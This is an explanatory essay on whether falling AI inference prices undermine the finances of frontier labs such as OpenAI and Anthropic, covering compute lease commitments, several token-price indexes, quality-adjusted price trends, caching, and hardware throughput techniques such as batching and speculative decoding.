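# Do falling inference costs undermine the business case of frontier AI labs?

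## What is the worry, and what do the labs buy and sell?

Frontier AI labs develop the most capable AI models available at a given time and sell the use of them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are the best-known companies that do little else. Their models run on specialised chips in data centres. The labs mostly rent this computing capacity, which the industry calls compute, under contracts that can last for years. The price of using a model has been falling, but the rent a lab has already agreed to pay does not fall with it. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) cites an index of average prices that dropped by more than half between late May and October 2026.

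The worry about the labs' business can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. Better software, chips and models lower the cost of a given amount of AI work.
2. Competition passes the saving to customers as lower prices.
3. The labs owe compute bills on terms that they agreed earlier.
4. The volume of AI work that customers buy does not grow enough to make up for the lower price.

Therefore the labs cannot earn back what they have committed to spend.

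The conclusion needs all four. A lab that could hold its prices as production got cheaper would keep the saving. If rents under existing contracts fell as fast as prices did, costs would shrink along with revenue. And if customers responded to a 60% price cut by buying three times as much, revenue would rise. People who expect this last outcome often invoke the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued that using coal more efficiently led people to burn more of it. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, objected that investors care about how much money is spent on AI rather than how much it is used, and that business spending had slowed sharply even while use surged.

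### Tokens, training and inference

Labs measure the use of their models in tokens. A token is roughly a short word or part of a longer one. Labs quote prices per million tokens and usually charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input). In July 2026, list prices for a million output tokens ranged from $4.25 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to $50 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026).

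The average price that customers pay is much lower, around a dollar per million tokens in the autumn of 2026, because many customers choose cheaper models and many tokens are cached input, which is text the lab has stored so that the model doesn't have to process it again. Chris Clark of OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models, told Phillips that cached tokens typically cost much less than others.

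The amount of work done per token also varies. A model working as an agent, carrying out a long task in many steps, may fail and try again, and each attempt uses tokens. PitchBook therefore concluded that the price per token is almost no guide to what a task costs. Companies also define a token differently. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, complained that the prospectus Anthropic filed for its initial public offering (IPO) gave no token volumes and no revenue or cost per token. Outsiders can see Anthropic's revenue rise, but they cannot tell how much of the rise comes from volume and how much from price, which is the subject of the fourth premise.

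Labs use compute mainly for training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, on very large amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. The analyst Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, treats training as a fixed cost and inference as a marginal one, because the lab pays for training once, however many customers it has, while each additional answer takes more computing. With enough revenue, a margin on inference can pay for training. The revenue needed depends on what the next model costs to train, which cheaper inference does not determine.

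The distinction is less clear once a lab has reserved its machines in advance. The lab owes rent on the machines whether or not it uses them, so an extra answer on an idle machine costs it very little. Most of the cost of inference is therefore fixed over a few months, but over a few years it behaves like a marginal cost, because more customers require more machines.

Models also differ in who may sell them. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models closed, so customers can reach them only through the lab or a company it has licensed. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so any company with suitable machines can run the model and sell access to it, with no training costs to recover. Open-weight models' share of business varies by market. Vontobel's *Open vs. closed models* cites academic research that gives closed models roughly 80% of global token use, but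 reports the reverse on marketplaces where developers choose among many models. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that only 3.6% of American businesses on the spending platform Ramp used open-source or Chinese models.

### Subscriptions and metered use

A lab can sell tokens for a flat subscription fee or charge for each one. Subscribers can use the model up to a limit. A subscription to ChatGPT Plus cost about $20 a month when OpenAI launched it in 2023.

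The choice between flat fees and token billing decides who pays for heavy use. Xu Chao (许超), in *补贴→Token计费→降价！* (2026), describes how this worked for GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant. Under flat fees, Microsoft reportedly lost more than $20 a month on the average user and as much as $80 on some of the heaviest. In June 2026 it moved all Copilot plans to token billing, so a $19 monthly fee now buys $19 worth of tokens.

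When inference costs fall, a lab that charges a flat fee keeps the saving until it lowers the fee or its subscribers use more. If the lab charges by the token, cutting the price reduces its revenue immediately unless customers buy more tokens in response.

Anthropic earns most of its revenue from business customers who pay by use. They supplied about $13.1 billion of its $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, according to the prospectus figures reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Many of these customers can cut their use, or leave, with little or no notice. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called the revenue repeatable "but not necessarily contractual". Anthropic has tried to secure longer commitments by offering cheaper tokens to businesses that sign for several years and promise a minimum spend.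 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wants to go further and charge large customers only for completed work, according to Roytburg. A fall in the cost of tokens would then not automatically lower the price of the job.

### From chip maker to customer

Customers pay the labs, the labs pay for compute, and whoever owns the machines pays the chip maker and the lenders.

The supply chain starts with the chip designers. Nvidia is the largest, and Google and Amazon also design their own chips. Next are the companies that own the chips and run the data centres. Some are large cloud companies with other profitable businesses, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Others are neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which mainly rent out AI chips, often bought with borrowed money. The labs come next, followed by the customers, who include both end users and software companies that build products on top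 of a model.

Some companies operate in several parts of the industry at once. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a draft paper on competition in the industry, divides it into infrastructure, models and applications, and notes that Google combines the first two. Falling prices therefore affect Google differently from a lab that rents its infrastructure. The cloud companies also sell the labs' models. Strauss and O'Reilly found that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also rent infrastructure to Anthropic.

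OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their buildings and chips, so these assets are on other companies' balance sheets. This has a large effect on who holds the debt. Anthropic spent $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of 2026, compared with roughly $321 billion in leases it had signed that had not yet begun, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

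Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such deal, in which investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company that exists only for this transaction. The company buys racks of Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks, and the chip supplier Broadcom has promised to cover part of the loss. Anthropic did not borrow the money, but it is still obliged to pay the rent.

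Some of the labs' agreements are take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer owes money for reserved capacity even if it goes unused. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic with an airline that leases aircraft. The airline's payments begin when the planes arrive, and its profit depends on filling the seats at a high enough fare. Anthropic typically signs for capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, so it has to guess how many tokens customers will want by then and what they will pay for each.

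### A worked example

Suppose a lab signs a contract to pay $100 million a year for machines. It expects them to produce 100 trillion tokens a year, which it plans to sell at an average of $2 per million, for $200 million in annual revenue. The average price then falls to $0.80 per million, but the lab still owes $100 million a year.

| Case | Average price per million tokens | Tokens sold in a year | Revenue | Left after the compute bill |
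|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | $2.00 | 100 trillion | $200 million | $100 million |
| Price falls, output does not change | $0.80 | 100 trillion | $80 million | −$20 million |
| Price falls, output triples and all of it sells | $0.80 | 300 trillion | $240 million | $140 million |

The figures are invented but not far-fetched. The index that Phillips cited peaked at $2.07 per million tokens and then fell below a dollar.

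At $0.80 the lab must sell 125 trillion tokens to cover its bill, and 250 trillion to bring in the revenue it first planned. Tripled output makes both possible, but only if the efficiency gain works on the machines the lab has already rented and customers want the extra tokens. A better chip in a rival's data centre lowers the price without increasing this lab's output. If customers still buy only 100 trillion tokens, two thirds of the machines' new capacity stands idle and the lab loses $20 million, the same as it would have lost with no improvement. The dispute over falling inference costs is largely about which of the last two rows describes the labs, or where they fall between them.

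The example also exposes a gap in one popular form of the worry. In November 2026, Phillips observed that the cost of renting AI chips had risen during the year while token prices had plunged, and concluded that the industry was operating at a growing loss. But labs rent chips by the hour and sell tokens by the million, so the two prices imply a profit or a loss only when combined with throughput, the number of tokens a machine produces in an hour. In the last row of the table, the price per token has fallen by 60%, the rent has not changed, and the lab is better off than it planned. Its rent could rise by up to $40 million without leaving it worse off than planned. Anthropic's own account doesn't fit Phillips's description well either. According to Kahn, the company says it earns more than two dollars in revenue for each dollar it spends on computing infrastructure, though it warns that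 it may be forced to cut token prices.

### What "undermine" could mean

Writers who argue that cheap tokens undermine the labs have different outcomes in mind. The mildest is a thinner margin, meaning that the lab keeps a smaller share of its revenue after costs. Suppose the lab in the example rents twice the capacity for $200 million and sells 200 trillion tokens at $1.50 per million, taking in $300 million. The share left after paying for compute falls from a half to a third, but the amount left is still $100 million. Investors who paid for a high-margin software company might be disappointed, but the lab could carry on for a long time.

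A poor return on the investment is more serious. The lab covers its running costs but never earns back what it and its backers put in, plus a reasonable profit. For example, a lab might spend $500 million to train a model and earn $100 million a year from it after running costs, until a newer model replaces it two years later. The lab would have lost $300 million. Evans thinks mobile networks are a useful comparison. Their data traffic grew by several orders of magnitude over 20 years and their industry now takes in about a trillion dollars a year, yet their share prices stayed flat because companies building on top of the networks captured the value. He thinks the labs are heading the same way unless something changes, though he does not treat the comparison as a forecast.

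The consultancy Bain & Company calculated that the AI industry would need $2 trillion of annual revenue by 2030 to justify its spending on compute, and would fall $800 billion short, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* raises the shortfall to more than $1.5 trillion, largely because it assumes that chips stay useful for only one to three years. Both figures cover the whole industry, so they don't show how much of any shortfall would land on the labs and how much on the companies that own the machines.

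A lab can lose money for years if investors keep funding it. In March, Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) put OpenAI's projected cash burn for 2026 at $14 billion. A lab becomes unable to pay when a bill comes due that neither its customers nor its investors will cover. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described how this could happen in remarks that Fortune (2026) reported in February. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and a lab that expected this to continue might commit to buying a trillion dollars a year of compute for 2027. If the growth then came a year late, or was fivefold instead of tenfold, the lab would go bankrupt. Amodei said he therefore buys less compute than the trend would justify. His example doesn't require token prices to fall, but a price cut that fails to bring in enough new business is one way to cause such a revenue shortfall.

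## How fast are AI prices falling?

Writers on AI costs use "price" to mean at least three things. The quality-adjusted price is the least a customer can pay for a fixed level of performance, such as a given score on a science test. The list price is the seller's published price for a million tokens from a particular model. The average price paid is customers' total spending divided by the number of tokens they used, across all models.

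These prices have moved at very different speeds. The quality-adjusted price has been falling about tenfold a year. Nearly all closed models kept the same list price through the autumn of 2026. Among American businesses on the spending platform Ramp, the average price paid fell by about half between February and October. On OpenRouter, it fell by 84% between January and late November.

Different measures of falling AI prices are easy to confuse. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, contrasted flat spending on OpenRouter with "collapsing token prices", which he said had fallen 13-fold year over year. That figure matches an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how fast the cost of achieving a fixed benchmark score is falling. But the average price OpenRouter's customers paid fell about sixfold from January to late November. Sellers therefore had to sell about six times as many tokens,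 rather than 13 times, to keep their revenue level.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

In 2025, Epoch AI measured the quality-adjusted price of AI models on six benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. For each benchmark, it took a well-known model's score as a threshold, found the cheapest model that reached it at each date, and fitted a trend line to those prices.

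One example of the method tracks the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. In March 2023, GPT-4 answered 33% of the questions correctly and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By November, a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, reached that score at $15. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku did so at $0.50 in March 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash at $0.13 in May, and Microsoft's Phi 4 at $0.12 in December. The line fitted to these prices falls 40-fold a year. Across all the benchmarks and thresholds, the annual fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest drops had come in the latest year of data and might not persist.

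Each step in the GPT-4 series is a different model, most of them from OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI never cut the price of GPT-4 itself 300-fold. The threshold for matching GPT-4 was also low. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing scores about 25%, and a small, cheap model needs to score only slightly higher to count as a substitute for GPT-4. Few customers using GPT-4 for difficult work would have accepted every one of these replacements.

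In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) refined the method by calculating the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the token price from its cheapest provider, using archived prices from April 2024 to October 2025. This accounts for reasoning models, whose answers can be expensive even when their tokens are cheap, because they work through a problem at length before answering.

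They then fitted this equation to the data, separately for each benchmark:

log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

The logit of a score is the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. It stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. The term b measures how much more a better score costs at a given date, and c measures how fast the cost of a given score changes. With natural logarithms and time in years, a c of −2 would mean that the cost falls about 7.4-fold a year. For their main estimate, Gundlach and colleagues dropped every model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, reasoning that cost-conscious customers would not choose it.

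The cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year on both the science questions and a set of competition mathematics problems. With all models included in the sample, the rate was smaller by almost a factor of two. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, was similar, but it rested on only 21 price observations and was consistent with no decline. After accounting for cheaper hardware and competition, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a decline of about threefold a year to better algorithms.

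The rate also depended heavily on performance. The cost fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest scores on the science questions, but 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. This is probably partly because a newly reached score is expensive at first, when only one or two large models can manage it, while the price of an easy score has already had years to fall. A single headline rate therefore averages over customers whose prices are falling at very different rates.

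Epoch AI more recently estimated, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Some scores got cheaper much faster than that. In one of its examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

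At a fivefold annual fall, the price of a given capability halves about every five months, and at 13-fold it halves in a little over three. The rate indicates how quickly a lab's model loses its advantage. Suppose a lab charges $5 for a level of performance that no competitor offers. If the quality-adjusted price falls tenfold a year, the lab should expect somebody to offer the same level for about 50 cents a year later. Customers who need nothing better will then pay 50 cents, to the lab or to someone else. Nobody can work out the lab's revenue from the quality-adjusted price without knowing how many such customers there are.

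### Why bills do not fall at the same rate

A customer's bill falls at the quality-adjusted rate only if the customer keeps doing the same work to the same standard and switches whenever a cheaper model can do it. Many customers move to the newest model instead, and new flagship models have not been getting cheaper. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol as the successor to GPT-5.5 in June 2026, it kept the price at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to the timeline in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic announced a month later, cost $5 and $25.

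If the quality-adjusted price falls tenfold in a year, a customer who was spending $1,000 a month can get the same results for $100. If the customer instead upgrades to a better model at the old price per token, the bill stays at $1,000. If the better model also uses twice as many tokens on each job, the bill rises to $2,000, despite the fall in the quality-adjusted price.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark on the models in their sample, regardless of score, had stayed flat or risen over time. Running SWE-bench Verified on some models had come to cost thousands of dollars. They attribute this to demand for better models, which are larger and reason for longer. In effect, users have used falling prices to get better answers rather than lower bills.

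That is the better case for the labs, because customers who always upgrade keep paying the flagship price, however cheap last year's performance becomes. Customers who decide that last year's performance is good enough are a greater risk to the labs, and a price index based on benchmark scores cannot show when customers make that choice.

### List prices

When OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July, it needed to sell five times as many Luna tokens to earn the same revenue from that model. But cuts to existing closed models are unusual. The news site overfeed.news recorded the listed prices of 421 paid models on OpenRouter every day from 22 August to 19 November 2026. Its *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) reports 732 price changes, 97% of them on open-weight models. Almost half of the open-weight models changed price at least once, compared with 6% of the closed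 models. This is to be expected, since several hosts compete to sell the same open-weight model, while a closed model has a single price list.

overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) lists 129 price cuts and 123 increases for the month. About half of all the changes returned a model to a price it had already had in the previous 30 days. A chart of daily listed prices would therefore show a lot of movement but little overall direction.

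Prices of new models don't show a clear downward trend either. An automated analysis, The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), compared price with release date for 358 models in OpenRouter's catalogue, released between May 2023 and November 2026. The trend was nearly flat for both open-weight and closed models. Closed models cost about 5.6 times as much as open-weight ones, and that gap had not measurably changed. This is weak evidence because the analysis used the catalogue from a single day, which omitted withdrawn models and listed older ones at their current prices. Those may be lower than their launch prices.

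List prices can stay flat while the quality-adjusted price falls tenfold a year, as long as each new model does more for the same money. What customers actually pay can also fall steeply, because it depends on which models they choose and how many of their tokens qualify for a lower rate.

### What customers pay on average

Of the three measures, the average price paid is the closest to a lab's income, because multiplying it by the number of tokens sold gives the lab's revenue from metered use. The labs do not publish this average, and outsiders can calculate it only for customers whose purchases they can see.

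Ramp's index covers what American businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. In September, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) put the average at $0.68 per million tokens, 41% below a peak of $1.15 in March. In late October, Phillips reported a fall of 48% from a different peak, $1.22 in late February, which implies a price of about $0.63. The peak probably changed because Ramp revises its spending figures as late transactions come in. The October price was about 45% below the old peak, so roughly half of the increase from 41% to 48% came from the change in peak.

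The price fell unevenly between those dates. Ramp gives an average of $0.72 for April, but figures Roytburg reports imply that Ramp's customers were paying OpenAI about $0.77 and Anthropic about $1.15 on 1 August. Unless the April average comes from a different sample, the price dipped in the spring, rose by midsummer and then fell again. Roytburg describes temporary jumps when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and OpenAI launched Sol, both expensive models.

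Ramp's customers may not be typical. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, explained in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that Ramp's daily figures on the use of Fable came from businesses that manage their token spending through Ramp, a group that leans slightly more towards technology than its usual sample. If the price index draws on the same group, it probably overrepresents firms that watch their token costs closely.

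The index that fell from $2.07 in late May to less than a dollar in October comes from Silicon Data, which publishes price benchmarks for AI. It covers a wider range of sellers than Ramp's index and averages the prices of more than 400 models each day, according to Salas in *LLM Token Expenditure Index*.

The fall roughly reversed an earlier rise. In June, Fortune (2026) cited the index as evidence that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. But the index tracks the average price of a million tokens, not total spending, so it showed that the price had doubled. By October, customers were again paying about as much per token as in late 2025.

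The research firm YipitData found that the average price fell by only 6% from January to the end of May (*What Can Nearly 2 Quadrillion Annualized Tokens Tell Us About LLM Pricing*, 2026). Much of the contrast with the other indexes is due to the dates, since YipitData's period ended just as Silicon Data's index was peaking and before OpenAI and Anthropic began cutting prices in the summer.

The measured price trend also depends on whose purchases are counted. YipitData combines purchases on OpenRouter with those of companies that buy models through cloud services such as Amazon's Bedrock. Together, the cloud customers spend about $20 billion a year, and many spend more than $100 million each. The prices they paid had not changed meaningfully since the start of the year, and they were shifting more of their tokens to high-end models. On OpenRouter, the average price had already fallen by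 about 15% by the end of March.

Prices fell more slowly in the first five months of 2026 than in the second half of 2025, when YipitData measured a drop of 39% overall, 44% on OpenRouter and about 20% among the cloud customers. Large companies' prices do fall, although more slowly than developers' prices, and the 6% figure is a poor guide to what happened after May.

The most recent data come from OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Between early January and late November 2026, the average price of a million paid tokens on the platform fell from $0.88 to $0.14, while total spending rose more than eightfold. The sample is very large, at 3.13 quadrillion tokens, but OpenRouter's customers can easily switch models and tend to look for bargains. In *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, Selland (2026) found that about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter went to models charging less than $1 per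 million input tokens. Models charging $5 or more, a range that includes the labs' flagships, handled 3.3%.

An average of $0.14 is also far below what the closed labs receive for their tokens on OpenRouter. In late November, open-weight models handled 78% of the platform's tokens, but closed models accounted for nearly three quarters of the spending. Closed models' tokens therefore cost about ten times as much on average as open-weight models' tokens, and the average price for closed models alone was about 50 cents.

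| Index | Purchases covered | Period in 2026 | Change in average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| YipitData | Companies buying through cloud services, plus OpenRouter | January to end of May | −6% |
| Ramp, as reported by Phillips | American businesses buying from OpenAI and Anthropic | Late February to October | −48% |
| Silicon Data, as reported by Phillips | More than 400 models from many sellers | Late May to October | −54% |
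| OpenRouter | Developers and companies using the platform | Early January to late November | −84% |

The Ramp and Silicon Data figures both start from a peak, so they show the largest falls the data allow. OpenRouter's figure starts in January, but its customers are the most inclined to look for lower prices. None of the four figures can substitute for a particular lab's average price.

### Price cuts and changes in what customers buy

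The average price customers pay can fall even when no seller cuts its prices. Suppose customers divide their tokens evenly between a model that costs $2 per million and one that costs $0.40. They pay $1.20 per million on average. If they shift to using the cheaper model for 75% of their tokens, the average falls 33% to $0.80, although neither list price has changed.

The same fall in average price can come with very different changes in revenue. The table below shows three ways the average price could fall to $0.80, each starting from 100 million tokens.

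| What happens | Tokens at the dearer model | Tokens at the cheaper model | Average price per million | Customers' spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 million | 50 million | $1.20 | $120 |
| Customers switch to the cheaper model | 25 million | 75 million | $0.80 | $80 |
| Customers keep their old use of the dearer model and add cheap work | 50 million | 150 million | $0.80 | $160 |
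| Sellers cut both prices by a third | 50 million | 50 million | $0.80 | $80 |

When customers add work on a cheaper model to what they already do, the average price falls by a third and sellers' revenue rises by a third. An index of average prices falls by the same amount in all three cases. When customers switch to the cheaper model, the effect on a lab depends on who sells that model. A lab that sells both models loses a third of its revenue, while a lab that sells only the more expensive one loses half, even though the average price of its own tokens has not changed.

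Citadel Securities (2026), a trading firm, suggested in June that a shift towards cheaper models might explain the early decline in Silicon Data's index. It quoted Silicon Data's explanation that the index can fall when providers cut prices, users choose more efficient models, or the market becomes less concentrated in expensive models.

The size of the fall also depends on how the index weights each model. Phillips describes Silicon Data's index as weighted by volume, while Salas describes it as weighted by expenditure. If the weights are shares of spending, an expensive model counts for more than its share of tokens. In the example, a spending-weighted index would fall from $1.73 to $1.40 after customers switched, a drop of 19% instead of 33%. Multiplying such an index by the number of tokens would not give total revenue.

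### Cached tokens

The average also depends on how many of the tokens are cached. An agent usually resends the earlier instructions, files and results to the model at each step of a task, so the lab has already stored most of what the model reads. On OpenRouter, an ordinary input token costs nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and an output token costs 28 times as much as a cached one.

At GPT-5.6 Sol's list prices, the average price per token can be much lower for an agent's request than for a human's. OpenAI charges $5 per million uncached input tokens, $0.50 per million cached ones and $30 per million output tokens. In October, the average request on OpenRouter carried about 3,500 tokens if it came from a human user and 86,200 if it came from an agent. If the human's request consists of 3,000 uncached input tokens and 500 output tokens, it costs 3 cents, or about $8.60 per million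 tokens. If the agent's request consists of 80,000 cached input tokens, 5,400 uncached ones and 800 output tokens, it costs about 9 cents, or $1.06 per million.

The agent's price per token is 88% lower, even though OpenAI hasn't changed its list prices and receives three times as much for the request. As agents account for a larger share of use, this effect alone lowers the average price per token. OpenAI also avoids most of the work of reprocessing the cached text, so the lower price per token doesn't necessarily mean a lower margin.

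The businesses that Ramp tracked in April paid an average of $1.42 per million tokens for GPT-5.5, which had the same list prices as Sol. Without discounts, an average that far below the $5 rate for new input is possible only if most of the tokens were cached. The average also varied widely by model. Businesses paid $0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, $1.00 for the more capable Opus 4.6, and $0.07 for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano.

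Agents made up 79% of token use on OpenRouter in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. OpenRouter infers this from the activity on each customer's access key, such as how often outside tools are called, so a person may be closely supervising some of these agents. In early January, the price per million tokens was $1.00 for agents and $0.82 for people typing their own requests. By the second week of November, it had fallen to $0.12 for agents and $0.41 for people. The price for people therefore halved in ten months, which is a large drop but much smaller than the headline figure of 84%.

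### How much of the fall comes from price cuts?

OpenRouter has estimated what caused the fall in its average price, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). Greater use of cached input accounts for 33% of the decline, the move to cheaper open-weight models for 28%, and the rising share of input tokens, which cost less than output tokens, for 16%. Together, these changes in the kinds of token and model that customers used account for more than three quarters of the estimated fall. New models that launched at lower prices account for about 3%. The remaining fifth presumably includes cuts to the prices of existing models.

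Price cuts seem to have mattered more among businesses on Ramp. Roytburg reports that from 1 August to early September, the average price they paid OpenAI fell by 38%, to $0.48, and the average price they paid Anthropic fell by 22%, to $0.90. Over about the same weeks, the share of tokens going to frontier models such as Opus, Fable and Sol fell from 53% to 45%.

A rough calculation suggests that this shift explains only a small part of the drop. If frontier tokens cost $1.21 (the midpoint of Ramp's April figures for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5) and all other tokens cost the same as Sonnet 4.6's, moving eight percentage points of use from frontier models to the others lowers the average price by about 5%. Even if all of that use had gone to GPT-5-nano, the cheapest model on Ramp's list, the average would have fallen by only about 10%. The rest of the drop must come from price cuts, more caching,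 or switching among models within each group.

Unlike OpenRouter's developers, Ramp's businesses traded down mainly to the labs' own cheaper models. Ramp found that mid-priced models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet accounted for most of the growth in tokens, and that open-weight models were not driving the trend. Anthropic loses the whole payment when a developer leaves Claude Opus for an open-weight model, but it keeps the customer when a business moves from Opus to Sonnet. The business then pays less per token, but a smaller model also needs less computing to run, so Anthropic's margin may fall by less than its average price.

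## What makes inference cheaper, and do owners of older chips gain too?

The cost of making tokens depends on what a machine costs per hour and how many tokens it produces in that time:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the machine ÷ millions of tokens it produces per hour

Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour to run, including rent and electricity, and produces 1,000 tokens a second, or 3.6 million an hour. A million tokens then cost $0.83. If better software doubles the chip's output, the cost falls to $0.42. Buyers of AI chips compare machines in the same way. InferenceMAX, a public benchmark, rates them by total cost per million tokens, according to Tom's Hardware.

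How much a lab with long contracts saves depends on which improvements work on the chips it already rents.

### How chips produce tokens

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through how a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips runs Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Each request has two stages. During prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once and store intermediate results for each of its tokens. During decode, they write the answer one token at a time, using the stored results instead of processing the prompt again.

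Both stages involve arithmetic, and both involve moving data between the memory and the parts of the chip that do the arithmetic. Since a chip can do the two at the same time, Epoch AI assumes that the slower one determines how long a stage takes:

time = max(time for arithmetic, time to move data)

In prefill, arithmetic takes longer than reading memory, because the chips read the model's parameters once and apply them to thousands of prompt tokens. In decode, they read the parameters again for every token of the answer. Kimi K2.6's parameters take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so each read takes about 0.87 milliseconds. If the rack serves only one customer, its arithmetic units are idle for nearly all of that time.

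Batching lets the rack write the next token of many customers' answers on each pass, so that they all share one reading of the parameters. For prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, Epoch AI calculates that decoding a batch of B requests takes 868 + 0.5B milliseconds. Reading the parameters a thousand times takes 868 milliseconds, and reading each request's own stored results adds 0.5.

By this formula, the rack produces about 1,150 tokens a second for a single request. A batch of 100 requests takes only 6% longer, so the rack produces about 109,000 tokens a second. Output keeps rising until the batch reaches about 870 requests. Beyond that, the speed of arithmetic limits output, and bigger batches only make each customer wait longer. Real racks are slower than the formula implies. After comparing its calculations with 111 test runs of an earlier Kimi model, Epoch AI lowered its estimate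 of the rack's maximum output by more than a third, to 400,000 tokens a second.

Measurements on newer hardware show the same effect. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results that the benchmarking body MLCommons published in November for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system. The system produced 804 tokens a second when handling five requests at a time and 48,929 when handling 1,536. At the same hourly cost, tokens would be about 61 times cheaper at the higher load. But each user received only 32 tokens a second instead of 161, and the first token took more than nine seconds to arrive for a tenth of the requests.

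The cost of a token therefore depends on how many customers a provider has and how long they are willing to wait, as well as on the hardware. A lab with heavy traffic can fill large batches all day, but a small company renting the same chips may not be able to.

The cost per token also depends on the length of the prompt. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. If the chips had to process every prompt from scratch, they would produce a fortieth as much output with the longer prompts for the same hourly cost.

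### Reducing the work for each token

A model needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per token for each parameter it uses. A model with a tenth as many parameters therefore needs about a tenth of the arithmetic, and the machine running it reads a tenth as much data.

Developers can make a small model more capable by distillation, which means training it to reproduce a larger model's answers. The small model doesn't match the large one at everything, and the developer must pay for the extra training. But once the small model is good enough for a job, any chip that can hold it can do that job more cheaply. This especially helps older chips, because a small model may fit on one chip and need no fast links to others.

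Another approach is to use only some of the parameters for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a routing step picks a few of the model's many parts, called experts, to process each token. A trillion-parameter model that activates 5% of its parameters needs about 100 billion operations per token instead of two trillion.

The saving in memory is much smaller. The machine still has to hold all trillion parameters, and when it serves a large batch, different tokens use different experts, so it reads nearly all the parameters. Mixture-of-experts models therefore run best on large groups of chips with plenty of memory and fast links. Older chips can run them, but less efficiently.

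Developers can also store the parameters as less precise numbers. A trillion parameters take up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 500 gigabytes at 4 bits, so a machine can read the 4-bit version four times as fast. A chip's arithmetic speed also generally doubles each time the precision halves, according to a hardware guide from Baseten, a company that runs models for other businesses. But rounding the numbers too coarsely can make the model's answers worse.

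An older chip may get only part of this benefit. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, can do arithmetic with 8-bit numbers but has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia added in the next generation, Blackwell. An H100 can still store parameters in 4 bits and convert them to a longer format before calculating. This saves memory and reduces the time spent reading parameters, which helps with decode, but it doesn't speed up the arithmetic that limits prefill.

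### Getting more from the same chips

Generating answers (decode) leaves arithmetic units idle, while processing prompts (prefill) leaves most of the memory bandwidth unused. Chunked prefill lets the rack process one batch's prompts while it generates another batch's answers. In Epoch AI's example with 870 requests, the two stages would take about 2.2 seconds one after the other and 1.3 seconds together, so the rack would produce two thirds more tokens with no new hardware.

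Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic differently. A small draft model guesses the next several tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass. Guesses that match what the main model would have written go into the answer, so one reading of the parameters can yield several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decoding speed but raises total output by a factor of only 1.6 to 2, because it doesn't speed up prefill.

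The gains from these techniques don't simply multiply, because batching, chunked prefill and speculative decoding all use the same idle arithmetic units. Once those units are busy, the techniques can't increase throughput any further. Epoch AI also thinks most large providers probably use speculative decoding already. If so, today's prices already reflect the savings from it.

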